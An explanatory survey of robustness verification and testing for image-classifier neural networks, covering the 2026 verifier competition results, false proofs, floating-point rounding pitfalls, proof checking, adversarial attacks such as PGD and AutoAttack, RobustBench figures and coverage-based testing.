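Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. The tool combines existing methods, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and adjusted slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that its developers think may be new. Vibecheck had no penalised answers, while the same group's older verifier, nnenum, had 58 and finished eleventh with 489.3 points.

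The gap between the top two tools depends heavily on the scoring. Every benchmark carries the same weight, so one problem in a benchmark of 18 is worth as much as 60 problems in a benchmark of 1,080. Vibecheck trailed α,β-CROWN by 65.4 points, and 38.9 of those came from one traffic-sign benchmark, where Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36.

### What the 94% consists of

Nearly a third of the problems (1,080) belong to safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers. Its two networks each have 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems. The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight benchmarks of image classifiers, which were much harder.

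| Benchmark | Problems | Proved | Violated | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom (indoor objects, moving camera) | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CORA (digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10) | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Networks trained with MTL-IBP | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
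| VGG-16, ImageNet | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved 80% of these problems, and they include 200 of the 209 that it failed to solve in the whole track. Of its 803 answers here, 251 were counterexamples, so "solved" often means that the network turned out not to be robust. No tool proved robustness for any of the traffic-sign problems, whose networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1.

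A verifier can also score highly because the problems are undemanding. The MetaRoom problems test whether a classifier keeps the same label when the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. Durand and colleagues tested far larger rotations, of one to five degrees.

The percentages also depend on how benchmark designers choose pictures. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they discarded the pictures that plain CROWN could verify without splitting, which made the benchmarks harder. For the vision transformers, they also discarded pictures for which an attack with 1,000 random starts found a counterexample. The MTL-IBP benchmark takes ten problems from each of six networks, and α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve three of every ten within 1,000 seconds. None of these percentages is therefore a certified accuracy, which would require a random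 sample of test pictures.

A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple shows the effect of this selection. It runs an attack and then calculates bounds with adjusted slopes, but it never splits a neuron. It solved 1,551 problems in the regular track, or 46%, including 149 of the 150 in a malware benchmark. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet it found counterexamples but proved nothing, because the selection had removed most of the pictures it could have verified. On an ordinary test set, this method would handle many of the pictures with little compute, and only the rest would need a stronger verifier.

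Developers can also adjust their tools to the benchmarks beforehand, which an ordinary user may not know how to do. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) instead ran eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, at a radius of about three grey levels. For ReLU networks on MNIST, at least one of the three GPU tools solved 2,308 of 2,500 problems, but all three solved only 948. On CIFAR-10, at least one of them solved 2,364 of 2,500, but only 102 of these answers were proofs. The tools date from 2021 and 2022, so the numbers are out of date. Still, the differences between tools suggest that a user whose verifier returns "unknown" should try another one.

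### How large the networks are

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014 with 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems about it, but some of these allow a change to only one randomly chosen pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 colour values. Changing one pixel affects only a small patch of the first layer and tends to leave most neurons stable, so the verifier has few cases to split. The resulting proof doesn't cover changes elsewhere in the picture.

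Some of the other large networks have very few inputs. One benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, and another has image generators with up to 68 million weights and five inputs. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input range directly, which it cannot do for a photograph.

The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks better show what verifiers can do when every pixel may change. Ladner and colleagues report 2.5 to 3.8 million weights for these networks, while the paper on clipping reports 14 to 32 million. The networks are small by either count and classify images of 32×32 or 64×64 pixels, but α,β-CROWN still left between a tenth and a fifth of the problems unsolved.

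Vision transformers are harder still. The two in the competition have only two or three layers and three attention heads, with 68,000 to 76,000 weights. They classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The problems let each colour value change by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, but α,β-CROWN could not settle 77 of the 200 problems within 100 seconds each.

Vision models in use are much larger. The base version of the original vision transformer, published in 2020, has 86 million weights, more than a thousand times as many as the competition's versions. Meta's image model DINOv3, released in 2025, has about 7 billion. Lipschitz certificates work for networks with billions of weights, such as LipNeXt, but only if the networks are designed for them. No result in the competition suggests that a verifier could prove an existing large vision transformer robust to changes across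 a whole picture.

### How many answers were incorrect

The organisers penalised 1,135 answers in the regular track as incorrect. Agate, an early version of a new tool, gave 955 of them, followed by NeuralSAT with 94, nnenum with 58, SuperSimple with 14 and ACT with 10. SobolBox had two, and CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had none.

These counts combine two kinds of error. One is a false proof, where the tool reports "proved" although a counterexample exists. The other is a report of "violated" with a missing or invalid counterexample, which counts as an error even if the network does violate the property. Agate's developer says that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. On safeNLP, Agate received 661 penalties, almost the same as the number of problems that other tools showed to be violated (662), so most of its 955 errors are probably missing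 or invalid counterexamples. False proofs are more dangerous because they could lead a developer to release a network that is not robust.

NeuralSAT's 94 penalised answers all came from two benchmarks. If it had returned "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

The counts also miss some errors, because a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or the benchmark's designer knows the answer. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool proved more than α,β-CROWN's 123. Nobody found a counterexample, partly because the designers had removed the pictures on which their attack succeeded. ACT may handle these networks better than the other tools, but a bug could have produced the same result. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar result from 2023, when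 Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a vision transformer benchmark. Those proofs were unsound because of a fault in how Marabou used an external solver.

### A stricter test for counterexamples

Until 2026, the organisers accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the specification to within a small tolerance, to allow for rounding. As a result, one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample slightly outside the permitted inputs, and both answers could count as correct.

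Under the new rule, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input, using a fixed version of the standard software ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output also satisfies the conditions exactly, the counterexample is valid and every tool that reported "proved" loses points. If the output misses them by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but no other tool loses any.

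For example, the two-neuron network is robust at (0, 0) with a radius of 1.24999, because the margin never falls below 0.00002. If a tool submits the point (1.24999, 0) as a counterexample, it still gets its points, because the input is allowed and the margin is within 0.0001 of zero. A tool that reports "proved" also gets its points. The rule avoids penalising a correct proof, but it sometimes rewards a point that is only nearly a counterexample.

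### Planting counterexamples to catch false proofs

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to find false proofs without relying on disagreements between verifiers. They trained 26 small networks to each misclassify inputs chosen in advance. A verifier that reports "proved" for a region containing one of these inputs is wrong.

The difficulty is that most verifiers begin with an attack, and an attack that finds the planted counterexample ends the run before the verifier tries to prove anything. The training therefore had two aims:

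- **Make the planted input a counterexample, but only just.** The training pushes the wrong class ahead by a small amount and stops there, because a larger lead would make the input easier to find.
- **Make the network resist attacks everywhere else.** The training also uses attacked inputs with their correct labels. It keeps those from the last 300 rounds, so that correcting one weakness does not bring back another.

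The researchers then attacked the finished networks with up to 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack. They kept the 206 planted counterexamples that these attacks failed to find. On two networks they measured, changing each input value by less than 0.001 was enough on average to restore the correct label, so the misclassified regions were very thin.

The benchmark exposed false proofs in three well-known tools. In their usual mode, which splits neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported proofs for ten problems that had a planted counterexample. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29 problems. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, although neither could process every network. On most problems, the tools ran out of time or returned "unknown".

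α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks for the same reason. Both calculate bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling, an operation that replaces each small window of values with its average. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, so that neighbouring windows never overlap. When they did overlap, it calculated incorrect bounds without any warning. The developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in its interaction with the commercial solver Gurobi but did not find the exact cause.

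This case also shows that agreement between two verifiers can be weak evidence if they share code. Checking a result with a separately implemented verifier that uses a different method gives stronger evidence.

The 2026 competition included a newer version of SoundnessBench with two larger networks and 60 problems. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found 45 counterexamples and received its only penalty of the competition. Vibecheck found 39 with no penalties, while NeuralSAT found 13 and received eight penalties. The stronger tools can evidently now find many planted counterexamples, so the benchmark will need better-hidden ones to keep testing their proofs.

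### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

Even a verifier without bugs can be wrong about a deployed network. Most proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers usually run networks with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits.

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. The number 2²⁴ + 1, or 16,777,217, needs 25, so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

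(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

A neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and the order of addition can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of pictures in a batch. On some systems it can vary from one run to the next.

A careful verifier rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up so that they enclose the result of exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that these bounds can still miss results the deployed network might produce. Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts it. In that order, every step is exact, and the verifier's bounds are both 512. If a computer instead starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones individually, rounding removes each one, and the result after subtracting 2²⁴ is 0.

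The researchers used such sums as hidden switches in a digit classifier. The network classified 98.11% of test digits correctly when the sum came out one way, but only 0.11% when it came out the other way. The table shows one of these networks running in two software libraries, PyTorch and Flux.

| Pictures per batch | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
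| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

Every cell uses the same weights. On a GPU with PyTorch, increasing the batch size from one image to ten alone changed the network from useless to accurate.

The researchers then tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including MIPVerify, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. All ten detected the switch in the network shown in the table, but all ten missed two others. One of those changed the predictions when the network ran at a different numerical precision from the verifier. The other used the sum of 512 ones and never activated in the eight environments tried, so the fault the verifiers missed in that network is possible but has not been observed. The researchers did not test PyRAT, which its developers describe as sound under floating-point arithmetic on a CPU.

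Someone designed these networks specifically to make a verifier return a wrong answer, so they do not show how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. They matter most to a buyer who receives a network from an untrusted supplier.

### False Lipschitz certificates

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested ordinary and manipulated networks. He started with Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier, which calculates with exact fractions. The certifier's Lipschitz bounds usually overestimate how fast the margin can fall, so they might have been loose enough to cover rounding errors.

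Murray found certification errors in networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Some pairs of inputs received different labels even though one of them had been certified as robust at the distance between them. These distances were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii, such as an l2 distance of 0.3 for MNIST, he searched around every certified test picture for an 8-bit picture with a different label and found none.

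He then added a large constant to every neuron in the networks' last hidden layer and subtracted its effect from the scores. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In floating-point arithmetic, the large values leave much less precision for the small differences that determine the label.

The two-neuron network shows how this happens. Adding 1,000,000 to each neuron's output and subtracting 2,000,000 from class B's score leaves the scores unchanged in exact arithmetic, so the network is still robust at (0, 0) for every radius below 1.25. But near 1,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart. At the input (1.22, 0), each neuron should output 1,000,001.22, which the computer rounds to 1,000,001.25. B's score becomes 2.5 instead of 2.44, tying it with A. The margin is therefore zero instead of 0.06, even though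 the input is within the radius proved robust.

The manipulated MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier classed 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures as robust at a radius of 0.3, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. He refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10. His search could have missed others. Verifying the certifier's code did not prevent these false certificates, because the code correctly checked a different network from the one being run.

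### Allowing for rounding

To correct for rounding, Murray calculates how far it could move the scores anywhere within the radius and requires a correspondingly larger margin. A larger Lipschitz constant would not help. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two almost identical inputs, so the rounded network has no finite Lipschitz constant.

In the manipulated two-neuron network, rounding can raise B's score by at most about 0.125, half from the two neurons and half from their sum. The exact margin at radius r is at least 2.5 − 2r, so a check that allows for rounding can prove robustness up to a radius of about 1.19. It correctly does not certify a radius of 1.22.

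On real networks, Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that he had refuted. It takes milliseconds per input on a CPU. The stricter check lowered certified accuracy only slightly, except on the CIFAR-10 network, where he recovered most of the loss by also running the network at higher precision before release and measuring its rounding errors. He also tried ERAN, the only other public verifier he knew of that is sound for floating-point networks of this size. Its GPU version at 32-bit precision could certify almost nothing on four of the five image networks, because its allowance for rounding error is so large.

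The Rocq proof assistant has checked the mathematics behind Murray's method, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The method covers only networks with fully connected layers and activation functions, such as ReLU, that introduce no rounding of their own. Tobler and colleagues' certifier has verified code, but its guarantee applies only to exact arithmetic.

Another approach is to control how the network runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* shows that interval bounds cover the deployed network if it always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and suitable rounding. That requires developers to keep the same processor, software and batch size, and to repeat the verification if a change to any of them alters the arithmetic. Developers can also use fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, because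 its rounding error is easier to bound.

### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

Proving that a whole verifier's code is correct is impractical because modern tools are large and change often. A verifier can instead record its proof, and a much smaller program can check the record. Marabou does this by saving its tree of case splits and, for each final case, a short calculation that rules it out.

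In the two-neuron network at radius 1, take the case where both neurons are on. A counterexample would have to satisfy all of these constraints:

- h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5
- h₁ = x₁ + x₂
- h₂ = x₁ − x₂
- x₁ ≤ 1

Adding the two equations gives h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, and doubling the last inequality gives 2x₁ ≤ 2. So h₁ + h₂ is at most 2, which contradicts the first constraint. The proof for this case consists of the multipliers 1, 1 and 2. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

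Finding the multipliers takes a solver, but a checker can verify them using only multiplication and addition. The checker must also confirm that the splits leave no case out. For this network, it needs to check the same three cases as branch and bound.

The original checker for Marabou's proofs was a C++ program that could contain bugs or rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues describe a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that whenever it accepts a proof, no counterexample exists. On two benchmarks, it took on average about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the original verification and checking.

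Such a checker would reject an incorrect bound like those from auto_LiRPA, as long as it had the correct equations for the pooling layer. A user could also trust a proof from a tool written by an AI agent without reading the tool's code, although the checker would still need careful inspection. Murray took a similar approach when he developed his proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT. He reviewed the definitions, assumptions and main theorems himself and relied on Rocq to check the proof steps.

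Checking proofs is harder for the fastest verifiers because the proof record has to cover every case, and β-CROWN can examine hundreds of thousands of them for a single problem. The competition does not yet require proof records, though Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a long-term goal. A record that passes Desmartin and colleagues' checker still proves robustness only for the network as computed in exact arithmetic, so the deployed network needs a separate allowance for rounding.

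## Testing: searching for violations instead of proving their absence

When a network is too large for a verifier, developers can still test it by searching its perturbation sets for counterexamples. The search only requires running the network and calculating its gradients.

One counterexample disproves local robustness for the picture and radius tested, but failing to find one doesn't prove robustness. Even long searches can miss counterexamples, as they did with the ones planted in SoundnessBench.

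A single counterexample does not refute every claim about robustness, however. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that a claim such as "90% robust accuracy" already allows for failures on some pictures. By contrast, any counterexample within the certified radius refutes a certificate for a particular picture.

### Following the slope

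Most searches treat the problem as optimisation. They look for the picture in the perturbation set that gives the highest loss. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an l∞ radius it works as follows:

1. Start at the original picture or at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change to each pixel.
3. Raise or lower every pixel by a fixed step, in whichever direction increases the loss.
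4. If a pixel has left its permitted range, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and check whether the label has changed.

The panda calculation was a single step of this kind.

The two-neuron network has counterexamples within a radius of 1.3 around (0, 0). Suppose the search starts at (0, 0.5) with a step of 0.4. Only the first neuron is on there, so raising either input lowers the margin. The search moves to (0.4, 0.9), (0.8, 1.3), (1.2, 1.3) and finally (1.3, 1.3), while the margin falls from 2 to 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.1, where the label is B.

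A search that starts in the left quarter of the square fails because both neurons are off there. The margin is 2.5 throughout that quarter, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. A random start lands there one time in four, but five independent starts all land there only about once in a thousand attempts, which is why testers use restarts. At a radius of 1.2, no counterexample exists, but a tester who sees only "none found" cannot tell that case from a stuck search at 1.3.

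### Training on the results of the search

Adversarial training uses the same search to improve the network. For each batch of training pictures, PGD looks for altered versions with a high loss, and the training step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those versions. In symbols, training tries to minimise

the average over training pictures of [the highest loss within ε of the picture].

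Brau and colleagues explain that adversarial training offers no guarantee because PGD may miss the highest loss. Developers have to attack the network after training to measure how well the training worked.

The benefit of adversarial training may also be limited to the kind of change used in training. In *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust networks, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the three networks trained to resist l∞ changes classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, because adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

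### Why standard suites combine several searches

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as the size of the network's scores. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is close to zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 therefore makes a network look robust to PGD without changing any labels. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work.

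Their remedy is a loss that does not depend on the scale. For a correctly classified picture it is

−(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the three scores are 9.2, 7.0 and 4.8, the loss is −2.2/4.4, or −0.5, and it stays −0.5 if all the scores grow tenfold.

The fixed step size is another weakness. Large steps can jump over a counterexample, and small ones may never reach it. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and goes back to the picture with the highest loss so far.

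They combined four searches into a suite called AutoAttack, which runs with the same settings on every network:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy**, for 100 steps.
- **Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the scale-free loss**, for 100 steps towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- **FAB**, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also for nine wrong classes.
- **Square Attack**, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients and runs the network up to 5,000 times.

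A picture counts as robust only if all four searches fail to find a violation. For three CIFAR-10 networks, the table gives the share of test pictures that survived each search at a radius of about 8/255.

| Network | Correct without attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, scale-free | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
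| Second | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Third | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Two of the searches defeat the first network on every picture, but the first search alone would make it look more robust than any CIFAR-10 network known today. FAB finds no violations on the third network, where the search without gradients does best. For the second and third networks, the combined figure is lower than any single search's figure because the searches succeed on different pictures.

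### Defences that passed weak tests

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers that proposed ways to make networks robust. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST network's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. For the exception, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the original testers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

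Similar collapses had happened before. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 worked mainly by hiding useful gradients, and that attacks designed to get around them succeeded. A later study examined 13 defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke them all.

AutoAttack made such mistakes rarer, but a fixed set of searches can still fail against an unusual defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that have two outputs for each class, a real one and a "dummy". If the dummy for "cat" gets the highest score, the system still answers "cat". Training steers altered cat pictures towards that dummy. A standard search tries to push the real "cat" score below any other score. The dummy's score is the easiest to raise, so the search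 ends at a picture that the system still labels correctly.

Yu and colleagues wrote a search that lowers both "cat" scores together. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it cut the measured robust accuracy of a leading defence of this type from 58.61% to 29.52%. The network was the same in both tests, so about half of its apparent robustness was due to the earlier search having the wrong goal.

### The current RobustBench figures

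RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank published networks, and also accepts results from stronger attacks. To keep AutoAttack reliable, RobustBench excludes networks that behave randomly, have generally zero gradients, or solve an optimisation problem while classifying.

The averages in the next table come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analyses the 186 robust networks in the catalogue. The best results come from Croce and colleagues' current listing.

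| Dataset and radius | Networks | Average accuracy without attack | Average robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 59.68% |

Ordinary networks classify 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 76.52% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, but they score 0.00% on both datasets at these l∞ radii. Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which leads on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly. The ImageNet leader, a large transformer, classifies 78.62% correctly.

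Bunzel ranks a network called MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%, while Croce and colleagues list it second, with 73.10%. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard shows both the AutoAttack result and the lowest result that any attack has achieved. Bunzel probably used the AutoAttack figures. If so, a stronger attack has already lowered MeanSparse's score by about two points and moved it to second place.

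The CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison all date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking may lag behind current research. Small differences in the ranking also mean little. The top two ImageNet networks are 0.12 percentage points apart, which is six images if the test used 5,000, as in RobustBench's own example.

Making a network more robust lowers its ordinary accuracy. Bunzel found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, compared with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design.

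### An upper and a lower bound on the same number

For a given network, test set and radius, some share of the pictures is both correctly classified and locally robust. Nobody knows this true robust accuracy exactly unless a verifier settles every picture, but tests and proofs limit it from opposite sides:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true share of robust pictures because it counts only those proved robust. Empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound because it can include pictures whose counterexamples the search missed. The gap between the two consists of pictures with neither a proof nor a counterexample. A better verifier raises the lower bound, and a better search lowers the upper one. These bounds hold only if the verifier is sound, the counterexamples are valid, and both figures refer to the same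 network, pictures, distance and radius.

Croce and Hein report both bounds for an MNIST network trained for provable robustness. At an l∞ radius of 0.3, its certified accuracy is 93.32% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%, so 64 of the 10,000 test images remain unsettled. The paper that introduced the network had reported 96.38% robust accuracy under its own attacks, which would have left a gap of about three points. Most of that gap came from counterexamples those attacks had missed.

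For the networks at the top of RobustBench, only the upper bound is informative. The gap between the bounds can be wide. For example, attacks on Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network almost always failed, but the verifier proved nothing. The true figure is probably much closer to the attack result than to zero. When Wang and colleagues replaced a weak proof method with a strong one on small networks, certified accuracy rose almost to the upper bound. This is only an analogy, so a safety argument that relies on it should state it as an assumption.

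Both bounds are also averages, so they don't show how the weakest inputs behave. Jung and Szyller created weak inputs to study. They took CIFAR-10 training pictures that lay close to a class boundary, gave each the label of the runner-up class, and trained the network on them along with the rest. They then searched for small changes that would bring back the original label. For one adversarially trained network, attacks at 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary pictures that the network classified correctly, but on 91.10% of the planted ones it had learned. This shows that a network can have a group of very fragile inputs while its average hardly changes. The second figure does not estimate how often real inputs fail, because the planted pictures had wrong labels and were chosen to be near a boundary.

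### Coverage: measuring how much of a network the tests exercise

Software engineers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, such as the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Line coverage is useless for a neural network because classifying a single picture runs practically all the code. Researchers therefore proposed coverage measures based on neurons.

In 2017, Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced neuron coverage with the tool DeepXplore. A neuron is covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input, and coverage is the share of neurons covered. DeepXplore alters an input by gradient ascent both to make several networks trained for the same task disagree and to activate a neuron that no test has activated yet. The other networks serve as the oracle. The changes imitate natural ones, such as different lighting or a small object blocking part of the lens.

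DeepXplore found thousands of inputs on which the networks disagreed, across five datasets including ImageNet, driving scenes and malicious files. Finding each one took about a second on a laptop. Darkening one driving scene made a network steer towards the guard rail.

Neuron coverage is easy to satisfy. In the two-neuron network, the single input (1, 0) turns both neurons on and gives 100% coverage at a threshold of zero. The network labels this input A, and the test does not reveal the counterexample at (1.3, 0).

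Sun, Huang and Kroening proposed stricter criteria in 2018, modelled on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation standards require for the most critical software. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In the network version, the conditions are the neurons in one layer and the decision is a neuron in the next. A pair of neurons is covered by two inputs if:

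- the condition neuron is on for one input and off for the other,
- every other neuron in its layer keeps its state, and
- the decision neuron changes its state.

In the two-neuron network, the sign of the margin can serve as the decision. The inputs (−1, 0) and (1, 2) cover the first neuron because it is off for one and on for the other, the second neuron is off for both, and the margin changes from 2.5 to −0.5. The number of requirements grows quickly, since there are 65,536 pairs of neurons between two neighbouring layers of 256.

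Sun, Wu and colleagues produced such inputs by adapting concolic testing, which alternates between concrete runs of a program and symbolic reasoning about it. Their tool runs the network on an existing test and records which neurons are on. It then picks an unmet requirement, writes the desired on–off states as linear constraints, and solves for the nearest input that satisfies them. For example, from (−0.5, 0), where both neurons are off, the nearest inputs that turn on only the first lie just beyond (−0.25, 0.25). If the new input is close to the original but gets a different label, it is a counterexample. The tool reached high coverage and found counterexamples on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. It solves the same kind of linear problem as an exact verifier, but only for selected activation patterns.

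### Does coverage predict defects?

Coverage would be useful as evidence if test sets with higher coverage found more faults. In 2019, Li, Ma and colleagues questioned whether they do. They found counterexamples spread throughout the regions that coverage criteria define, and no strong link between a test set's coverage and how many of its natural pictures the network misclassified. They concluded that coverage-guided tools probably found faults because they searched for misclassifications, and that coverage contributed little.

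Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2020 by adding a term rewarding higher neuron coverage to existing attacks. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured certain classes. In the same year, Yan, Tao and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks were better than coverage-guided generation at exposing defects and at improving the network through retraining. Yang, Shi and colleagues confirmed this in 2022 with a larger network and higher-resolution images.

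Neuron coverage is also a poor way to choose which pictures to label first. In 2022, Weiss and Tonella compared methods using more than 30,000 trained networks and found that starting with the pictures on which the network was least confident worked better than ranking them by neuron coverage.

Supporters of coverage criteria replied that the early ones were too crude. In 2023, Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed a measure based on how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed, including how neurons vary together. It tracked the diversity of a test set well, and tests guided by it exposed a wider variety of errors. This supports using coverage to diversify tests, but a coverage percentage still does not estimate robustness, and none of these criteria limits how many counterexamples remain.

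### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test checks a relation between the outputs for two related inputs, so the tester does not need to know the correct output for either. Local robustness is one such relation. Metamorphic testing is most useful for input changes that are hard to describe with a distance.

In 2018, Tian, Pei and colleagues tested steering networks with a tool called DeepTest. They added rain, fog, blur and other effects to driving pictures and required the steering angle to stay about the same. A car can safely follow slightly different paths, so requiring exactly the same angle would have raised many false alarms. Instead, they reported an error only if the squared difference from the human driver's angle exceeded a set multiple of the network's average squared error on unaltered pictures. DeepTest found thousands of errors in three leading networks from a self-driving competition.

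Some relations can also reveal bugs in the training program. If a developer swaps the red and blue channels in every training and test picture, a correct program should learn roughly as well as before. In 2018, Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues planted bugs in the code of two image classifiers, and relations of this kind caught 71% of the bugs. A robustness proof would miss such a bug because it takes the trained weights as given.

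A metamorphic test is reliable only if its relation holds for the inputs being tested. Rotating a picture preserves the label for most objects, but a 6 turned upside down is a 9. The test also checks only the strengths of rain or blur that someone tried, while the front-layer proofs described earlier cover a whole range of strengths.

### What a test report has to disclose

A robust accuracy figure means little without a description of the search behind it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that such figures are particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation. A widely used checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises, calls for varied attacks, attacks adapted to the defence, and a check that each search has converged. For the result to count as evidence, a reader needs to know:

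- **The property and the pictures.** The report should give the distance, the radius, the number of test pictures and how the testers chose them. RobustBench's documentation shows why this matters. One network scored 52% on 50 pictures under two of AutoAttack's searches, but 59.53% on the full test set under all four. The stronger test gave the higher figure because the 50 pictures were a small and unusually hard sample.
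- **The searches.** The report should name each search, its loss function and its software version, and list anything left out. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) does this well. It states that its tests used a quarter of the pictures and omitted FAB, and that its figures are therefore about half a point higher than RobustBench's.
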